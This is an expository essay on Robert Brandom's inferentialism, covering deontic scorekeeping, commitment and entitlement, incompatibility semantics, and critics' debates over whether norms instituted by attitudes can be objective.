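Brandom's other argument is about the order of explanation. Habermas describes speakers as intending and expecting a response. Brandom thinks we can understand such attitudes only in creatures that already make claims, so they can't explain what making a claim is. He concludes that people could make claims and draw inferences even if no speaker ever expected an answer, though they would be rather unlike us.

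This last argument gives Brandom a good reason not to start from a speaker's expectations, but it doesn't show that he can start from an onlooker. The comparison with dancing even seems to help Habermas, since dancers have to respond to each other's movements, and an onlooker who only records those movements accurately isn't dancing.

Other philosophers find more conversation in Brandom's account than Habermas does. *Inferentialism and communicative action* (2002) points out that his speakers inherit commitments and entitlements from one another, must justify their claims when challenged, and use expressions that depend on one another's words. If a jeweler says, "My uncle made it," and a customer asks, "Did he sign it?", the customer's "he" refers to the uncle only because of the jeweler's remark. Sebban, in *Jeux dialogiques et processus discursif*, argues that Habermas reduces communication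 to dialogue in a narrow sense and overlooks how people coordinate their different perspectives. Shared pronouns don't fully answer Habermas, though, because a juror can also say "he" of a man a witness has mentioned without ever speaking to her. Challenges are more promising, because a witness has to respond to them.

### Calling on someone to answer

Wanderer builds on Brandom's remark about challenges to argue that Brandom's account needs a second-person relation. If nobody could challenge the jeweler's claim, she would never have to defend it, and it would carry no responsibility. So a practice of making claims must include challenges, although *Making It Explicit* introduces them as "auxiliary" speech acts.

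A challenge must also call on someone to respond. If the customer says, "That can't be gold, it's far too pale," and the jeweler understands him but says nothing, she loses her entitlement to the claim just as she would by giving a bad answer. According to Wanderer, this is because she can refuse a challenge but can't merely ignore it. She might ignore a simple request for her reasons, since it doesn't imply that anything is wrong with her claim. And if a juror silently suspects her of lying, she has nothing to refuse.

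The relation need not be intimate, or even face to face. In Wanderer's sense, a speech act can address everyone who comes across it, as long as it calls on them to acknowledge it in what they do. Wanderer thinks Brandom can add this relation to his account because it was already implicit there. This seems right about challenges, and it lets Brandom keep his onlookers, who can track the challenge and whether the jeweler has met it.

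In *"Yo!" and "Lo!"* (2009), Quill Kukla and Mark Lance go further, arguing that philosophers have concentrated too much on plain statements such as "There is a rabbit," which anyone with the right evidence may make. "Lo, a rabbit!" is different because it expresses the speaker's own sighting. A friend who hears it may then state that there is a rabbit, but he isn't entitled to say "Lo!" until he sees it himself. "Yo, Emma!" calls on one person in particular, and if Emma hears it and walks on, she snubs the speaker.

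Kukla and Lance argue that all speech has something of "Yo!" in it, because even someone making a plain statement calls on other people to take it up. They also describe "holdings", in which one person holds another to a norm that already binds her, as in "But you promised!" A locked diary seems to be a counterexample to the claim about all speech, unless the diarist counts as addressing herself. Brandom could settle for the weaker claim that there would be no commitments if people never called on one another to honor them.

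### The queen's shilling

Someone may know what her neighbors will hold her to and still deny that she owes it. Brandom illustrates undertaking a commitment with a deliberately simplified story about army recruitment in eighteenth-century Britain. A man who accepted "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer had joined the army. Officially, the coin replaced a signature because many recruits could not write. In practice, disguised officers offered it in taverns to men who had drunk away their own money, and the men learned what they had done when they sobered up.

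Fossen reports that the American philosopher Robert Pippin raised an objection in 2005 about a man who did something that the standing practice counted as enlisting. Pippin argued that most of us would deny that the man was truly committed, but he thinks that on Brandom's view the man was. If so, Brandom seems to leave no room for criticizing a practice that everyone follows.

Fossen answers that any account of what a practice commits people to is itself somebody's interpretation, which others can dispute. He imagines that the officers secretly admit that a tricked man hasn't really enlisted, but keep up the pretense. The man may expect them to punish him if he stays away, but it doesn't follow that they are entitled to punish him. Fossen calls a practice farcical when people treat it as if it created genuine commitments but, according to someone keeping track, it doesn't. He notes that Brandom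 himself puts "recruiting" in scare quotes when telling the story.

The case is harder if the officers aren't pretending. An objector can still call the practice farcical, since Fossen's definition requires only that somebody interpret it that way. But the officers can reply that she has misunderstood how men enlist, and neither side is privileged in advance. She needs reasons that bear on what they already accept, so she could ask whether they would honor a contract that somebody had tricked them into signing. An I-we theorist could use this argument too, because the same community has norms about contracts. The two accounts differ if the community hears the argument and still agrees that tricked men must serve. On a simple I-we account, the objector is then wrong by definition, whereas on Brandom's she may be right.

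Brandom doesn't apply this consistently. He says that a community can't be mistaken about its own greeting gestures or about who is really married. Fossen thinks this fits badly with Brandom's attack on communal verdicts, and points out that people disputed their communities' views of marriage in the controversy over gay marriage. Whether a practice is mere convention depends on what else people are committed to, so even the claim that it is arbitrary can be challenged. For example, it may not matter which hand people raise in greeting, but it would if they raised the left only to those they considered inferior.

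In his reply to Habermas, Brandom mentions a possible basis for stronger criticism. Perhaps everyone who gives and asks for reasons thereby undertakes to treat other speakers in certain ways, whether or not they acknowledge it. The officers expect the recruit to answer for taking the coin, so they treat him as someone who can undertake commitments, but they make sure he doesn't know he is undertaking one. If treating him as someone who can undertake commitments commits them to being open with him, they are violating a commitment of their own. Brandom doesn't endorse this approach, and notes that the words "morality" and "ethics" never occur in *Making It Explicit*. To defend it, he would have to show that merely making claims commits people to something this substantial.

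## Keeping score of commitments and entitlements

To decide whether the officers are violating a commitment of their own, we would have to work out what follows from things they have said and done. Brandom thinks people in conversation do this to one another all the time. In the third chapter of *Making It Explicit*, he calls it deontic scorekeeping ("deontic" means concerning what people are bound or allowed to do).

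Brandom adapts the idea of a conversational score from David Lewis, whose *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) likens conversation to baseball. Lewis counts outs, balls and strikes as part of the score, along with runs. Each pitch can change the score, and the score affects what later pitches can do, since a strike puts the batter out only when he already has two. Brandom's score consists of commitments and entitlements. *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (Brandom 1998) takes the significance of a speech act to be how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to others and acknowledge as their own.

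In conversation, each person keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including her own. Unlike baseball, conversation has no official scorer, and these scores can differ. Nobody needs a written list to keep score. For example, if a friend says she never eats meat and then orders the lamb, we ask her about it.

### What a listener does with a claim

When a speaker makes a claim, a listener who follows Brandom's procedure does roughly this:

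1. She adds the claim to the speaker's commitments.
2. She adds whatever follows from it, given the speaker's other commitments and the facts as the listener sees them.
3. She looks for commitments that are incompatible with one another, and withdraws the speaker's entitlement to them.
4. She decides whether the speaker is entitled to the rest. The speaker may have a good reason for a claim, or have seen for herself, or have heard it from someone who was entitled to it. Often the listener simply has no cause for doubt.
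5. If the speaker is entitled to the claim, the listener treats others who heard it as entitled to repeat it.

Steps 2 and 4 rely on different kinds of inference. Some inferences pass on commitment. A woman who says that a bottle holds hydrochloric acid is committed to the claim that it holds an acid, whether she likes it or not. Other inferences pass on only entitlement. A red sky at sunset may entitle a sailor to say that tomorrow will be fine, but he can agree that the sky is red without saying anything about tomorrow.

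A listener can't just keep adding consequences, because a new claim may undo an earlier inference. In Brandom's example, someone strikes a dry, well-made match. We may infer that it will light, but not if we learn that it is in a very strong electromagnetic field. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, which shields it from the field, we may again infer that it will light, unless the room has no oxygen. Brandom thinks ordinary reasoning is nearly always like this. We can say that the match will light "other things being equal", but he doubts that anyone could list the other things in advance.

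A listener may therefore have to revise much of the score after hearing only one more remark. This also fits Brandom's case against regulism, because a listener who can tell when to drop an inference isn't consulting a complete list of exceptions.

### Default, challenge and deferral

Step 4 seems to threaten a regress. If a speaker were entitled to a claim only after giving a reason for it, and to that reason only after giving another, nobody would be entitled to say anything. Brandom avoids this by treating entitlement as the default. A man who says that his name is Peter, or that it rained this morning, is entitled to his claim until somebody gives him cause to defend it.

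In the simplest case, a listener challenges a claim by asserting something incompatible with it. Her challenge is then also a claim, and the speaker can ask what entitles her to it. If challenges needed no entitlement, a child could take away all his parents' entitlements by asking "Why?" after every answer.

A speaker can answer a legitimate challenge in several ways. She can give a reason by making another claim from which the first one follows. If she was reporting something she saw, she can point out that she had a good view and can recognize such things reliably. She can also defer to whoever told her. When a patient repeats his doctor's advice and a friend questions it, he may properly say, "Ask my doctor." Because his claim rests on the doctor's, it is now her job to defend it, and if she can't, he loses his entitlement too.

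If the speaker has no answer, she remains committed to her claim but loses her entitlement to it, and nobody else can acquire an entitlement from her. This loss is an internal sanction, like barring the man from the festival.

The procedure is definite enough for a computer to run part of it. *John MacFarlane's GoGAR* presents a short program that simulates how agents' scores change when one of them makes, disavows or challenges an assertion. GoGAR stands for "the game of giving and asking for reasons", Brandom's phrase for the practice as a whole. The program assumes that all the agents can hear one another, so an entitlement acquired by testimony passes to everybody at once. In actual conversation, someone who hears a claim but misses its retraction may go on repeating it for years.

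The simplest version of this game includes no asking, which may seem odd. Millson argues in *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons* that a practice containing only assertions and inferences would not be a practice of making claims, and that creatures able to assert must also be able to ask questions. Brandom can reply that an incompatible assertion already functions partly as a question, since it gives the speaker something to answer. But only a listener with a rival claim can challenge the speaker this way. A listener who merely wonders how the speaker knows, which is a common reason for asking, has no way to find out.

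### Three people and a bottle

Ann, Ben and Cleo are in a school laboratory, looking at a bottle of clear liquid. All three believe that acids turn blue litmus paper red, and that the paper on the bench is fresh. Ben also believes that every acid burns skin. Cleo knows that vinegar is an acid and has often spilled it on her hands. She has also heard that somebody mixed up the labels yesterday.

| What happens | Ben's score on Ann | Cleo's score on Ann |
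|---|---|---|
| Ann reads the label and says, "This liquid is an acid." | Committed to three claims: it is an acid, it will turn the paper red, it will burn skin. Entitled to all three. | Committed to two claims: it is an acid, it will turn the paper red. Entitled to neither, because the label may be wrong. |
| Cleo says that somebody mixed up the labels. Ann answers that Dev, who filled the bottle, told her it was an acid. | Same commitments. Ann loses her entitlement when Cleo speaks, and regains it when she defers to Dev. | Same commitments. Ann is now entitled to both, through Dev. |
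| Ann dips the paper in the liquid. "It's still blue," she says. | Adds a commitment to the paper's having stayed blue. This conflicts with her claim about the liquid, so she loses her entitlement to that claim and to what followed from it. | Adds the same commitment and finds the same conflict. Ann loses her entitlement to both earlier claims. |
| Ann says, "Then I was wrong," and takes back her claim. | Committed only to the paper's having stayed blue. Entitled, because she saw it. | Committed only to the paper's having stayed blue. Entitled, because she saw it. |

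Ben's first score includes a commitment that Ann would not recognize if she, like Cleo, knew about vinegar. He adds it because he thinks it follows from what she said, just as the jeweler's customer added that nitric acid wouldn't mark the ring. By the end the two scores match, although Ben and Cleo still disagree about acids. Ben drops the claim about skin from his score because its only support was the claim that Ann has withdrawn.

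The test also affects other people. Ben accepted Ann's claim and might have repeated it, so he now has to change his commitments. Dev loses his entitlement in the scores Ann and Ben keep, though he isn't in the room and may be telling somebody else about the acid at that moment.

The litmus test counts against Ann only because of what Ben and Cleo believe about the paper. If Cleo thought the paper was spoiled, she could leave Ann's entitlement in place, since spoiled paper might stay blue in acid. The inference from "acid" to "red paper" can be undone in the same way as the inference about the match.

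Brandom introduces commitment and entitlement as counterparts of the traditional notions of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this analogy can't be right, and doubts that commitment is really a normative notion. Cleo's first score shows why the analogy is at least imperfect. We normally assume that a person who is obliged to do something is permitted to do it, yet Cleo takes Ann to be committed to a claim she isn't entitled to. Ann's commitment still seems normative enough, because having spoken, she ought to defend her claim or take it back, and she is plainly permitted to do either.

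### Incompatibility and entailment

Brandom defines two claims as incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. A person can still be committed to both, as Ann briefly is when she sees the paper. Brandom's definition concerns what a person is entitled to if she says that the liquid is both an acid and not an acid, even though the liquid can't be both.

Taken literally, the definition is a little too strict, because Ann isn't entitled to say that the paper stayed blue until she withdraws her claim about the acid, even though she is looking at the paper. Most of us would say that her observation defeats the earlier claim and that she is still entitled to the observation. The definition treats the two claims alike, so a scorekeeper must also judge which one Ann has better reason to keep. That is why the table leaves her entitlement to the observation unchanged.

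Entailment can then be defined in terms of incompatibility. A claim *p* entails a claim *q* when everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. If I(*p*) is the set of claims incompatible with *p*, this means that I(*q*) is a subset of I(*p*).

We can check this on a language with only four claims, all about the same animal:

| Claim | Claims incompatible with it |
|---|---|
| It is a dog | It is a cat; it is a bird |
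| It is a cat | It is a dog; it is a bird |
| It is a mammal | It is a bird |
| It is a bird | It is a dog; it is a cat; it is a mammal |

"It is a dog" should entail "It is a mammal", and it does, because the only sentence here that is incompatible with "It is a mammal" is "It is a bird", which is also incompatible with "It is a dog". The reverse entailment should fail, and it does, because "It is a cat" is incompatible with "It is a dog" but not with "It is a mammal".

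The result depends on having enough claims in the language. If we delete "It is a cat", then "dog" and "mammal" are each incompatible only with "bird", so by the definition being a mammal entails being a dog. Brandom can say that speakers of such a poor language couldn't distinguish the two by what they rule out. But they might still look at a horse and call it a mammal without calling it a dog. So to capture everything about how people use a word, we need to count the circumstances in which they apply it as well as its incompatibilities.

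The test is also stricter than everyday inference. "The paper is spoiled and can't change color" is incompatible with "The paper will turn red", but not with "The liquid is an acid", so by the definition, the liquid's being an acid doesn't entail that the paper will turn red. Ben and Cleo reach that conclusion by adding their belief that the paper is fresh. Much of scorekeeping consists of inferences like this one, which depend on background beliefs the speaker may not share.

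### Understanding someone with different beliefs

On Brandom's view, anyone who understands Ann's remark knows what it commits her to, but Ben and Cleo disagree about that. If a claim's content depends on what follows from it, and what follows depends on all of a person's other beliefs, then Ben and Cleo seem to attach different contents to "acid". No two people share all their beliefs, so it would seem that no two people ever mean the same thing by anything.

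*Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, made this worry about holism well known. Holism is the view that the meaning of each expression depends on its relations to many others. The worry applies to disagreement as much as to agreement. Suppose Ben says that acids burn skin and Cleo says that some don't. If they mean different things by "acid", they aren't contradicting each other, and Ben couldn't learn from Cleo that he was mistaken.

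Brandom's answer begins by distinguishing the inferences people make from the inferences they ought to make. By using the same word, Ann and Ben make themselves answerable to a common standard, whatever each of them believes about it. On this view, Ben is wrong about what follows from "acid". He has the same concept as Cleo but has misjudged one of its consequences, as a chess player might misjudge the consequences of moving a bishop while still playing chess. This requires a standard that can go beyond what any of them thinks, so the answer depends on Brandom's account of objectivity.

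He also denies that people need the same beliefs to communicate. Suppose Ben learns that Ann is happy to handle vinegar, and then hears her say that the bottle contains an acid. Ben can keep one list of what he thinks follows from her claim, given his own beliefs, and another of what she would accept. He can use the first to predict how the liquid will behave if she is right, and the second to predict what Ann will do. She may well put a finger in it. With only one list, he would either misjudge what she was about to do or fail to learn anything about the liquid.

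People often move between such lists when they report what others say. If Ann says, "The stuff on the top shelf is an acid," and Ben knows that the stuff on the top shelf is Dev's cough syrup, he can tell Dev, "Ann thinks your cough syrup is an acid." Ann would not put it that way, because she doesn't know the liquid is cough syrup. But Dev learns from Ben's report which liquid she made her claim about, and can draw his own conclusions.

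This shows convincingly that communication can survive many differences in belief, but it doesn't explain how Ben gets started. To list what Ann would accept, he has to know what she believes, and he learns this mostly from other things she says, whose content depends on still further beliefs. In practice he begins by assuming that she uses her words much as he uses his, and corrects this assumption when it causes trouble. That works well when two people agree about most things. If Ben and Ann disagreed about nearly everything that followed from "acid", we would need a reason to say that they were making mistakes about one concept rather than using two, and their use of the same word wouldn't be enough.

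### Moves in a game or tools in a workshop

*Scorekeeping* suggests a game, and Brandom says that the game of giving and asking for reasons is at the core of using language. *Games and Workshops* (2010), a draft paper, argues that this is the wrong model and proposes a carpenter's workshop instead. Bishops and hammers are both defined by how people ought to use them and by their relations to other things, such as pawns or nails, but their norms get their authority from different sources. A bishop ought to move diagonally only because chess players treat other moves as illegal, so a player can break the rule but the rule itself can't be mistaken. A workshop exists to build things, so one way of arranging it can be better than another, and a carpenter who defies tradition may be using her hammer well if she builds a better house.

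*Making It Explicit* says that beginners need only learn to distinguish the performances their fellows treat as correct from those they don't. Brandom doesn't assume that beginners can pursue goals yet. He thinks we can explain how beliefs lead to other beliefs without mentioning action, but we can't explain action without mentioning beliefs, because acting for a reason already involves them. To intend to put a ball through a hoop, for example, a person must know what would have to be true for her to succeed.

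*Games and Workshops* disputes the assumption about beginners. An iron bar needs no goals to respond to damp air by rusting. But the performances that people treat as correct share no physical feature that a learner could respond to. Even a beating with sticks, Brandom's own example of a punishment, can be a mark of approval at some religious festivals. The paper compares the learner to a dog called Mac, who can tell which animals and people will submit to him. A cocker spaniel and the girl across the street both will, though they are alike only in how they respond to his behavior. Mac can pick them out because their submission matters to what he wants. The paper concludes that beginners in language must likewise have goals before they can speak.

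This is a plausible account of dogs and children. As the paper recognizes, it doesn't by itself show that language isn't a game, since only creatures with goals can play chess, and chess is still a game. The paper argues that Brandom's only reason for thinking of language as a game no longer holds, so we are free to see assertions as tools and their truth as a kind of success in using them.

Success is a poor guide to whether an assertion is correct, however. Suppose Ann wants to stop Ben from drinking a glass of water she has poured for herself. She says "That's acid," and he puts it down. Her assertion achieved its purpose, but it was false. The workshop model could exclude this case by saying that the proper purpose of an assertion is to inform people, not to frighten them. But informing people means telling them something true, so the model would then be relying on the notion of truth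 it is meant to explain.

The workshop model fits the rules for words better than it fits single assertions. In the eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier held that all acids contain oxygen, and chemists who followed him would infer "This contains oxygen" from "This is an acid". In 1810 Humphry Davy argued that what we now call hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, and chemists eventually gave up the inference. No discovery about bishops in chess could show in this way that they ought to move differently.

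Brandom can partly answer with a distinction, cited in the paper, between "hollow" games such as chess and "solid" ones such as baseball, which involve actual balls and bats. Language is solid because people respond to what they perceive and act on what they conclude. The paper objects that the rules of a solid game may still not be answerable to anyone's needs. In baseball, for example, a disappointing season gives nobody a reason to think that three strikes is the wrong number. But Davy's contemporaries had a reason to doubt their rules for "acid", and it was internal to scorekeeping. Those rules led them from what they observed in the laboratory to incompatible commitments. They could see, without asking what chemistry was for, that they had to change an inference, explain away an observation or stop calling the substance an acid.

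## How norms made by attitudes could still be objective

Chemists who followed Lavoisier were wrong to think that every acid contains oxygen. Yet on Brandom's account, people made the standard for using the word "acid", so it is puzzling how most experts could be wrong about what follows from meeting that standard.

Brandom holds that we should explain normative statuses through normative attitudes, a view called normative phenomenalism. The name recalls an older phenomenalism about physical objects, on which facts about tables and trees come down to facts about how things look, feel and sound to people. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, quotes the general recipe from *Making It Explicit*, on which the facts about which things belong to a kind supervene on the facts about which things people take to belong to it. This means that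 what belongs to the kind could not have been different unless people had taken things differently. At the hominids' hut, for example, nobody could gain or lose the right to enter unless somebody began to treat somebody else differently.

### A world without norms

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf gave an early version of this view in *On the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672). He held that the physical world is complete without offices, debts or property, and that intelligent beings add these by what he called imposition. When a farmer sells a field, the soil doesn't change, but the right to plow it passes to the buyer. Pufendorf thought that God had imposed the most important norms. Brandom agrees that the world has no norms until somebody imposes them, but holds that people do the imposing.

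In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that a rational being is subject only to laws it gives itself, which he calls autonomy. Brandom reads this as the claim that norms in general bind people only because they acknowledge them. A chess player has to keep her bishop on the diagonals because she has agreed to play chess, whereas gravity pulls on a climber whether or not she accepts it. Brandom's version is looser than Kant's. Kant thought that all rational beings give themselves the *same* moral law, so he did not have to worry that they might acknowledge whatever suited them.

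Brandom can combine Pufendorf and Kant in this way without claiming that we could describe attitudes in non-normative words. Lauer finds three layers in his account. Statuses rest on attitudes, attitudes rest on dispositions to sanction, and sanctions are a matter of reinforcement. Only the reinforcement layer takes us out of normative vocabulary, and Lauer says Brandom officially regards it as possible but optional. A phenomenalist can therefore say that a man owes $10 because people take him to owe it, and deny that we could ever describe "taking him to owe it" in non-normative words.

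Lauer credits Rosen (1997), in *Who makes the rules around here?*, and others with the objection that our everyday idea of a sanction already presupposes norms. Defining sanctions as reinforcement avoids this objection but brings back the problem of mistaken punishments. Either way, Brandom has to explain how people can be wrong, because that problem comes from the idea that attitudes make statuses, whatever attitudes are.

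### Greetings, marriages and mass

Suppose a man goes on a diet whose only rule is that he may eat whatever he thinks the diet allows. He can't break this rule, so he isn't on a diet. Wittgenstein makes the general point in the *Investigations* that if whatever seems right to someone is right, we can't talk about "right" at all. Brandom's version of autonomy comes close to having this problem. If a norm binds me only because I acknowledge it, and I also decide what it requires, I can never violate it.

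On Crispin Wright's account in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), an individual like the dieter can be wrong if other people can correct him. But nobody is left to correct the whole community, and Wright accepted that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet." A community whose members all agree therefore can't be wrong, just as the dieter couldn't be on his own.

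Brandom thinks that whatever a community treats as correct is correct for some norms, such as those for greetings and marriages, but not for concepts such as mass. Whether the universe has enough mass to eventually collapse under its own gravity doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and everybody could be wrong about it forever. Brandom takes this independence from our opinions to be part of how we use the word "mass". He therefore needs people's attitudes to create a norm by which all of those attitudes could be wrong.

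People can create a norm and let something they don't control determine what it requires. If two friends bet $10 on whether it will rain in Boston on Saturday, they create a debt, but the weather determines who owes it. Both may be wrong about who owes it, for example if it rained while they were asleep. The bet also shows that Brandom's recipe is too simple if we take it literally, because different weather could have changed who owes the money without any change in anyone's attitudes. In his reply to Habermas, Brandom describes people as granting things "a certain sort of limited authority" over whether what they say is correct, much as the friends grant authority to the weather.

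The friends can do this because they already have the word "rain", whose standard of correct use goes beyond their opinions. Nobody could have given the word that standard by betting on rain. Brandom has to explain what people must do for the correct use of any of their words to depend on how the world is.

### One witness, two descriptions

One of Brandom's examples comes from a trial. The defense attorney claims that a man who has just testified is a trustworthy witness, while the prosecutor thinks the man is a pathological liar. She can report the attorney's claim in two ways:

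- "The defense attorney claims that the man who just testified is a trustworthy witness."
- "The defense attorney claims of a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness."

Philosophers call the report that keeps to the attorney's own terms *de dicto*, and the report that begins "claims of a pathological liar" *de re*. In the *de re* report, "pathological liar" is the prosecutor's description and "trustworthy witness" is the attorney's. She uses her own description to say whom his claim is about and to imply that he is mistaken. She isn't accusing him of believing that pathological liars make trustworthy witnesses. The attorney can reply that the prosecutor claims *of a trustworthy witness* that he is a pathological liar.

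These reports put into words the two lists that Ben kept on Ann, one based on his own beliefs and one on hers. Brandom uses such lists to explain objectivity, roughly as follows:

1. Where her two lists differ, a scorekeeper treats the one based on her own beliefs as showing what a speaker is *really* committed to, and the other as showing what he *takes* himself to be committed to.
2. Everyone else does the same, including to her, and nobody keeps an official score.
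3. So each perspective contains a distinction between what is correct and what somebody takes to be correct, although people disagree about which claims fall on which side.

In a passage Lauer quotes, Brandom concludes that all perspectives share "the structure, not the content" of this distinction. The prosecutor and the attorney disagree about whether the witness is trustworthy, but they agree that calling him trustworthy doesn't make him so.

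A scorekeeper can also apply the distinction to everyone else at once, as Humphry Davy more or less did when he denied that all acids contain oxygen. Applying it to herself is harder, because she can't sensibly say, "I believe he is lying, but he isn't." But she can say that something she believed last year was false, and she can admit that some of her present beliefs are probably false without knowing which ones. She can also see that other people treat her as she treats them, and that she isn't exempt from error.

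Brandom's scorekeepers therefore never have to treat even unanimous agreement as the final test of correctness. If every juror thinks the witness is honest, each still understands how the witness could have deceived them all.

### An acid that nobody has mentioned

In the last chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom gives another argument for objectivity, directed at theories that explain a sentence's meaning by the circumstances in which people may properly assert it. Suppose Ann is entitled to say, "This liquid is an acid." She then also seems entitled to say, "I am entitled to say that this liquid is an acid," and vice versa. If the circumstances for asserting a sentence fix its meaning, the two sentences mean the same thing, and Ann can't talk about the liquid without talking about herself.

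Brandom thinks we can avoid this by using both commitment and entitlement. We can then ask which claims are incompatible with a given claim, as well as when people may assert it. He shows in this way that "*p*" differs from "I am committed to *p*", and even that neither entails the other. The following table applies the test to Ann's bottle:

| Further claim | Is it incompatible with "This liquid is an acid"? | Is it incompatible with "Ann is committed to the claim that this liquid is an acid"? |
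|---|---|---|
| This liquid is pure water. | Yes | No, since Ann may be mistaken. |
| Ann has never thought or said anything about this liquid. | No | Yes |

By Brandom's test for entailment, the claim about water shows that Ann's commitment to saying that the liquid is an acid doesn't entail that it is one. The claim that Ann has never thought about the liquid shows that its being an acid doesn't entail that she is committed to saying so.

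The argument seems to apply to whole communities too. The liquid might be water even if everyone took it to be an acid, or an acid even if nobody had ever thought about it. If this is right, "This liquid is an acid" can't mean that we all agree to call it one, and Wright's conclusion doesn't fit how we use the word.

There is a complication, though, because Brandom defines incompatibility by what a speaker can be entitled to. Suppose Ann says, "This liquid is an acid, but I'm not committed to its being one." By saying that it is an acid, she commits herself, so she can't be entitled to deny that she is committed. The definition then seems to make the two halves of her remark incompatible, although both could have been true if she had kept quiet. (The British philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to a similar oddity in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is.")

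Another person's perspective solves this problem. Cleo can say without oddity that the liquid is an acid and that Ann isn't committed to its being one. Cleo's claim about Ann has the same content as the claim Ann would make about herself using "I", so the claim that the liquid is an acid must differ in content from the claim that Ann is committed to its being one. This fits Brandom's view that objectivity requires more than one perspective.

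But nobody can play Cleo's role for a claim that *nobody* is committed to. Anyone who says that the liquid is an acid and that nobody has ever been committed to its being one refutes herself, because she commits herself to it by saying so. To describe a fact that nobody is committed to, she has to talk about another time or a merely possible situation. A geologist, for example, can say that a lake was acidic long before there were people, when nobody could have been committed to anything. We understand her, but to explain how, Brandom needs to say more than that people keep score on one another's present claims.

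Brandom thinks there were facts before there were people. He takes facts to be true claims, in the sense of what someone could truly claim rather than the act of claiming it. In the reply to Habermas, he points out that before anyone used concepts, it was already a fact that nobody was using them. He still holds that we can't understand what a fact is without understanding what it is to make a claim. These views can seem inconsistent, but he replies that one concept may depend on another even if the things themselves don't. Suppose a physicist builds a machine to produce a new kind of particle. We can't understand what the machine is without the idea of the particle, but the machine exists before the first particle does.

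The same reply helps with norms. Brandom says that facts about commitments exist only because people attribute and acknowledge commitments, whereas the mass of the universe does not depend on anyone's attitudes. So he can agree with Pufendorf that people created norms without implying that they also created the universe's mass.

### Lucky days

Both of Brandom's arguments describe how people use a concept if they *treat* it as objective. In an invented fishing village, people believe that some days are lucky, and they argue about which. Mara thinks it is Tuesday, and her brother says she is wrong and it is Thursday. Each distinguishes the days that are lucky from the days somebody takes to be lucky, and neither has the final say. They would also agree that a day could be lucky without anyone knowing it, and that everybody might be wrong about Tuesday. The word "lucky" therefore passes Brandom's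 tests just as "acid" does, even though there is no fact about which days are lucky.

The villagers' observations could lead them to revise their beliefs about lucky days. In the reply to Habermas, Brandom says that his account of objectivity depends on perception and action as well as on commitment, entitlement and differences of perspective. If the villagers infer from a day being lucky that the nets will be full, an empty net on a Tuesday will leave Mara with incompatible commitments. After enough empty nets, they might conclude that no day is lucky. But if they can always blame an empty net on some secret offense against the sea, their observations will never count against their beliefs, and though they understand that they could be wrong, they will have little chance of finding out.

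The differences between perspectives supply only the form of objectivity. Observation adds a constraint, since people can't choose what they will see, and what they see may force them to give up claims they would all prefer to keep. Even then, a community might never make the observation that would correct it. Brandom allows that one could dispute whether he has constructed "enough objectivity", for example for the concepts of a mature natural science.

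Several critics think Brandom has constructed only an appearance of objectivity. Lauer mentions Daniel Laurier's *Pragmatics, Pittsburgh Style* (2005) and Ronald Loeffler's *Normative Phenomenalism* (2005) among works that express this doubt, and explains it by imagining an observer who watches the scorekeepers from outside. When the prosecutor distinguishes what the attorney is really committed to from what he thinks he is committed to, the observer sees only that two people have different attitudes. If attitudes are all there is, then as far as the observer can tell, no norm goes beyond what the people in the practice accept, although they think their norms do.

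McDowell has a related worry that a practice might have all the structure Brandom describes and still be a game whose moves are not about anything. Lauer agrees that keeping score isn't enough, since chess players do it too. Adding contact with the world isn't enough either, because a soccer player who passes a ball to a teammate hasn't said anything. But he thinks the worry goes away once the players treat one another's claims as correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone accepts, because treating a claim this way is already treating it as true or false.

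Lauer answers the objection about the observer by arguing that nobody could be under the illusion of being a thinker, because anyone who takes himself to think is thinking. He adds that a visitor from space who watched *us* would also see only attitudes, and would be missing something if he concluded that our talk was a complicated but meaningless game. We should therefore question the assumption that whatever an outside observer can't see isn't there.

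The comparison with the visitor is persuasive up to a point, since it would be odd to hold Brandom's scorekeepers to a standard we would fail ourselves. But the reply about illusion proves less than Lauer needs, because thinkers can still have some norms that are less objective than they take them to be. The villagers really are thinking, and they really mean something by "lucky". Their only mistake is to suppose that there are facts about which days are lucky.

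Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, accepts that Brandom secures a weak sort of objectivity, but argues that it is incompatible with Brandom's phenomenalism. Wu describes normative attitudes as a kind of communal assessment, which fits poorly with Brandom's attack on communal verdicts. But the conflict doesn't depend on that description, because it is hard to see in what sense attitudes made a status that can differ from every attitude anyone ever has.

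### From actual attitudes to proper ones

By the final chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom explains statuses by the attitudes it would be *proper* to adopt, not the ones people actually have. He calls his phenomenalism "normative" for this reason. He can therefore say that the chemists who followed Lavoisier were wrong even while they agreed, because they ought to have judged differently.

Lauer thinks this move, rather than the scorekeeping of the earlier chapters, unifies the book, and that Brandom misdescribes his own work when he suggests otherwise. On Lauer's reading, the people who interpret a practice supply the standard of propriety. To say what an eighteenth-century chemist committed himself to by calling a liquid an acid, a historian has to use her own knowledge of chemistry to work out what really followed, not just record which inferences he and his colleagues accepted. She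 then goes from observing the practice to taking part in it, as one more scorekeeper whose score may be wrong.

Some philosophers think this makes the account circular. Lauer reports the argument from Peter Grönert and Sebastian Rödl, and says Loeffler explains the thought behind it well. The historian uses her chemistry as the standard because she takes it to be correct, not because it is hers, and she would change it if she found that it was wrong. She therefore already distinguishes what is correct from what she or anyone else takes to be correct. Explaining statuses by proper attitudes is circular if proper attitudes turn out to be those that match the real statuses. Grönert concludes that Brandom ends up rejecting the phenomenalism he started from.

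Lauer answers that Brandom was trying to describe in a simpler vocabulary what people must *do* to count as saying something, not to translate talk of meaning into other terms. Similarly, someone can state what counts as a serve in tennis without playing tennis. Brandom later called this kind of explanation "expressive bootstrapping". It would be circular if he described the scorekeepers' behavior with words like "means" and "believes", but he uses "committed" and "entitled" instead. On this reading, he may use normative words freely.

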